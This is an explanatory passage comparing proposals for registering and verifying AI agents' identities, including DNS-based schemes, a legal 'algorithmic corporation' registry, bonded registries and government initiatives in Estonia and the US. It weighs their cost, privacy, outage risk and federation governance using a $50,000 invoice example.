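Domain companies aren't waiting for the IETF. In July 2026, Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined one of their projects, DNSid, the rival to ANS. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf became an adviser to Innovation Labs, then a division of the domain company Identity Digital. According to CircleID, a company called Known took over DNSid in September.

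DNSid is meant to keep an agent traceable to a responsible party even after its key or its domain's owner changes, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German overview of the rival proposals. Cerf also wants to know what authority an agent has, where that authority comes from and who is liable for its actions. A DNS record can point to evidence on these matters, but someone still has to produce it.

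Identity Digital says it runs more than 34 million domains, so it would benefit if agents needed domains. Verisign, which runs .com, has proposed its own DNS records for agents.

Groundmark, a smaller project led by Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain seller Tucows, has no central registry. Domain Brief describes how it handles a call:

1. The agent signs its request.
2. The receiver finds the agent's public key in a DNS record that DNSSEC protects.
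3. An identity service confirms the details about the operator and discloses how it checked them.

Groundmark suits the manufacturer because it starts with the incoming call. The manufacturer could also accept only identity services that check applicants' details against official company records. But a thief could use a careless service or set one up, so the manufacturer would still have to choose which services to trust.

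### A government registry of keys

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in detail for compulsory registration. They start from the problem that it is hard to tell which AI caused a loss, since agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They separate "thin" identification, which links an agent's action to a human, from "thick" identification, which distinguishes the agents themselves, as lasting actors with their own goals, so that a legal penalty affects the right one.

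They propose to solve both with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's own only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate.

A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys. It could also record what each key permits, for example deals of up to $10,000 in a certain market until a certain date. The supplier's agent would sign its invoice, and the manufacturer would check the signature and the limits against the registry. An invoice for $50,000 from an agent with a $10,000 limit would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect a check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.

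For thick identification, they rely on incentives. An A-corp that breaks a contract or causes harm can lose its assets, and without money it can't buy the computing power its agents need. The agents in charge therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and disappear, so the survivors should behave like single, consistent actors.

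This argument assumes that agents pursue long-term goals and avoid losses that would get in the way. It works less well against an A-corp set up for a single fraud, because a thief would give up a nearly empty company for $50,000. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to avoid A-corps that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. But to do that, the manufacturer would need to know an A-corp's assets, which a record of owners, keys and permissions doesn't show. The human owners would be identifiable, though they might be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

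Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary registration wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator. Dishonest agents can lie about their credentials. Sometimes both sides of a deal want secrecy, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. They therefore argue that the law should require agents to register before they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that agents are registered. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

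*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry that doesn't depend on government mandates. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level adds legal protections to encourage operators to join. The full level requires the operator to post a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that can compensate victims, and to accept a contract for settling disputes.

If the supplier's company turned out to have no assets, a bond would help the manufacturer more than a list of owners would. However, a $50,000 bond covers only one false invoice of that size. If the agent sent the same invoice to 100 companies and they all paid, each could recover about $500 from the bond.

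Werbach would run the registry on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues would avoid blockchains because they want a public authority to be able to link an agent to a known person.

### What governments have done so far

No country seems to require registration of AI agents as such. Estonia may be the first to offer it. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Estonian cabinet approved a bill on November 12, 2026, that would let people register an "agent code". Parliament still has to pass the bill.

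Estonia's proposed code would link a person to the software that acts for them. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that authorities could use a shared register to check whom an agent represents. The government first planned to let companies register too and to allow several agents per person, but it has since narrowed the first stage to one agent per individual. Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims.

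Liina Vahtras, the minister behind the bill, had argued in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026) for closing an "accountability gap" before businesses depend on agents. But the first stage leaves businesses out, so an Estonian supplier couldn't register its invoicing agent.

US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the Federal Trade Commission would use the registry to record which agents people have chosen, evaluate agents, and list trusted providers. Online platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to let those agents act for their users. The proposal is still a discussion draft, and it covers consumers and large platforms, not invoices between companies.

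In August, Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said the US government also lacks a common system for its own agencies and called for digital identities for agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

China requires registration of generative AI services offered to the public but, according to Forkast, treats agents as just another such service. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include an invoicing agent. Both kinds of record describe a product and its provider, but don't give the manufacturer a key to verify a caller.

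### How the four answers compare

| | Worldwide public layer | Known partners only | Sector or consortium | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact between strangers | Possible, though the record may show only a domain | Not possible | Possible between members | Possible if both countries accept the record |
| Damage if an intruder controls the keeper | False records for operators anywhere | False records for one partner | False records for members | False records for a country's operators |
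| Who can observe lookups | The keeper and perhaps DNS operators | The partner | The consortium, which competitors may run | The state |
| Recognition abroad | The same names work everywhere | The contract settles it | As far as membership extends | Other countries have to agree |
| Likely funding | Fees for names and certificates, or donations | Each company pays its own costs | Membership fees | Taxes or registration fees |
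| Whom a victim can sue | The operator, if someone can identify it | The partner, under the contract | The member, and the keeper if the rules allow | The registered operator, but often not the state |

The second column is enough for known suppliers, and the manufacturer can avoid the risks in the others. The other answers are worthwhile mainly for first contact with a new supplier. Even then, a worldwide record that shows only a domain name adds little to what the supplier's website provides. A government record would identify a company to sue, but it wouldn't show whether the company delivers what it sells.

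An outage also affects more companies when they all use the same keeper. A registry that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If it is the only registry worldwide, every company that depends on it has to wait during those hours. If 50 registries of equal size each fail for nine hours at different times, the total delay is the same, but each outage affects only 2 percent of suppliers. The manufacturer could work through most outages by keeping copies of records for a day, but it might then accept an agent for up to a day after the agent is revoked.

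Separate national registries would need to recognize each other. Fifty countries negotiating in pairs would need 1,225 agreements (50 × 49 / 2). Arbel and colleagues suggest common minimum standards, similar to the arrangements under which countries already recognize each other's companies. They admit this would be slow, but expect other countries to follow if a few large ones start.

Somebody also has to pay for checking operators, and nobody did these checks properly for UDDI. To use invented figures, suppose an employee costs $66,000 a year and can check ten operators a day, or about 2,200 a year. Each check then costs $30, which is little compared with a $50,000 invoice. But a registry with a million operators would need about 455 employees and $30 million for every round of checks. If the operators pay, the organization running the registry earns more by admitting more of them, so someone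 else should audit its work.

If the keeper of a worldwide registry makes a mistake, the manufacturer may have trouble recovering its loss, because it probably has no contract with the keeper and merely read its public records. A consortium has an advantage because it can write compensation into its membership rules. But its members would have to agree to pay for it, and they could well refuse to cover a $50,000 loss in return for a $30 fee.

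### Who finds out about a lookup

If the manufacturer queries a registry whenever an agent calls, the registry's operator can work out who the manufacturer's suppliers are, how often they send invoices and when it starts looking for new ones. A competitor would find this valuable. DNS has a similar problem. Almost every online transaction starts with a DNS query, according to APNIC's *Authoritative DNS over encrypted transport at OARC 45*, so a person's queries reveal much of what they do online. Encrypting a query hides it from eavesdroppers but not from the server that answers it.

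When a manufacturer looks up a known supplier in the supplier's own directory, the query reveals very little, because the supplier already knows that it sent an invoice. Queries to a government registry could reveal the most. If the law required a check on every agent, and each check involved a query, the state could record most of the deals involving agents. Arbel and colleagues would let an A-corp's owner stay hidden from the other party unless investigators needed the name, but the registry could still record the other party's queries.

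There are three ways to reduce what a keeper learns:

- The calling agent can bring a recent statement of its status, signed by the keeper. The manufacturer then doesn't need to contact the keeper at all. If statements last an hour, a revoked agent can go on calling for up to an hour.
- The manufacturer can download the whole list and search its own copy. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, a list of 326 members takes about 10 kilobytes and a list of a million agents takes 32 megabytes. A list of a billion agents would take 32 gigabytes and would change constantly, so this works for a sector but hardly for the world.
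- An independent service can forward queries from many companies. The keeper then sees the queries but not who sent them. The companies have to trust that the service and the keeper don't compare notes.

DAWN may not do much about this. The wording Danyliw reviewed in August committed the group to "consider" both confidentiality and integrity. The October charter requires integrity but mentions privacy only as something existing protocols should support where needed.

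At the Vienna session, Oscar de Dios asked for a way to hide some registry entries depending on who is looking. A supplier may want its customers to find its invoicing agent without showing competitors a full list of its agents. But a registry that hides entries is harder for outsiders to audit, because they can't easily tell a private entry from a missing one.

### Who decides which registries count

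Supporters of federation hope for worldwide reach without a central authority. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), for example, describes DAWN's aim as a decentralized framework for discovery across domains. Federation divides some of the power. If 50 organizations run registries, none of them holds all the records, sees all the lookups or can stop everyone's business by going offline.

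But a thief could start a fifty-first registry and fill it with fake suppliers, so someone has to decide which registries to trust. There are three main ways to do this.

The manufacturer could examine each registry itself. A large bank might do that, but a small company will probably accept the list of trusted registries that comes with its software. The software's maker would then decide which registries thousands of companies trust, much as browser makers do with certificate authorities.

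A common body could keep the list of trusted registries, as in the ANS plan for a shared bundle of root keys. It wouldn't handle individual agents' records, but it could admit a careless registry or remove an honest one. Control over which registries belong to the federation would therefore be as centralized as control over a single registry.

Registries could also recognize each other without a master list, but the danger is that recognition spreads. Suppose each registry accepts five others and also accepts every registry that those five accept. A manufacturer that chose one registry would then rely on as many as 31 registries (1 + 5 + 25). If each had a 1 percent chance of serious failure a year, the same invented figure used for certificate authorities, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 27 percent. If recognition stopped after one step, the manufacturer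 would rely on six registries and the chance would be about 6 percent.

A federation also needs fair voting rules. If every registry has one vote, a company can gain votes by setting up several registries, which is a Sybil attack using registries instead of agents. If votes depend on the number of agents, the largest registry may control the federation, and every registry has a reason to register agents that do nothing. Receiving organizations should also have votes, because they lose money when a registry is careless. A rule change could require a majority of registries and a majority of receiving organizations.

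Emergencies need a faster procedure, since a vote among 50 members could take weeks. A small committee could be allowed to suspend a registry within hours, provided it publishes its evidence and people outside the committee review the decision within days. The manufacturer should still be able to overrule the federation in its own software, either to block a registry it distrusts or to keep dealing with a supplier whose registry has just been suspended or removed.

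A worldwide registry therefore isn't necessary for the $50,000 invoice. A common format for records and signatures would be more useful, because the manufacturer could use the same software to check a British supplier through one registry and an Estonian supplier through another. The manufacturer would still have to decide which registries to trust.
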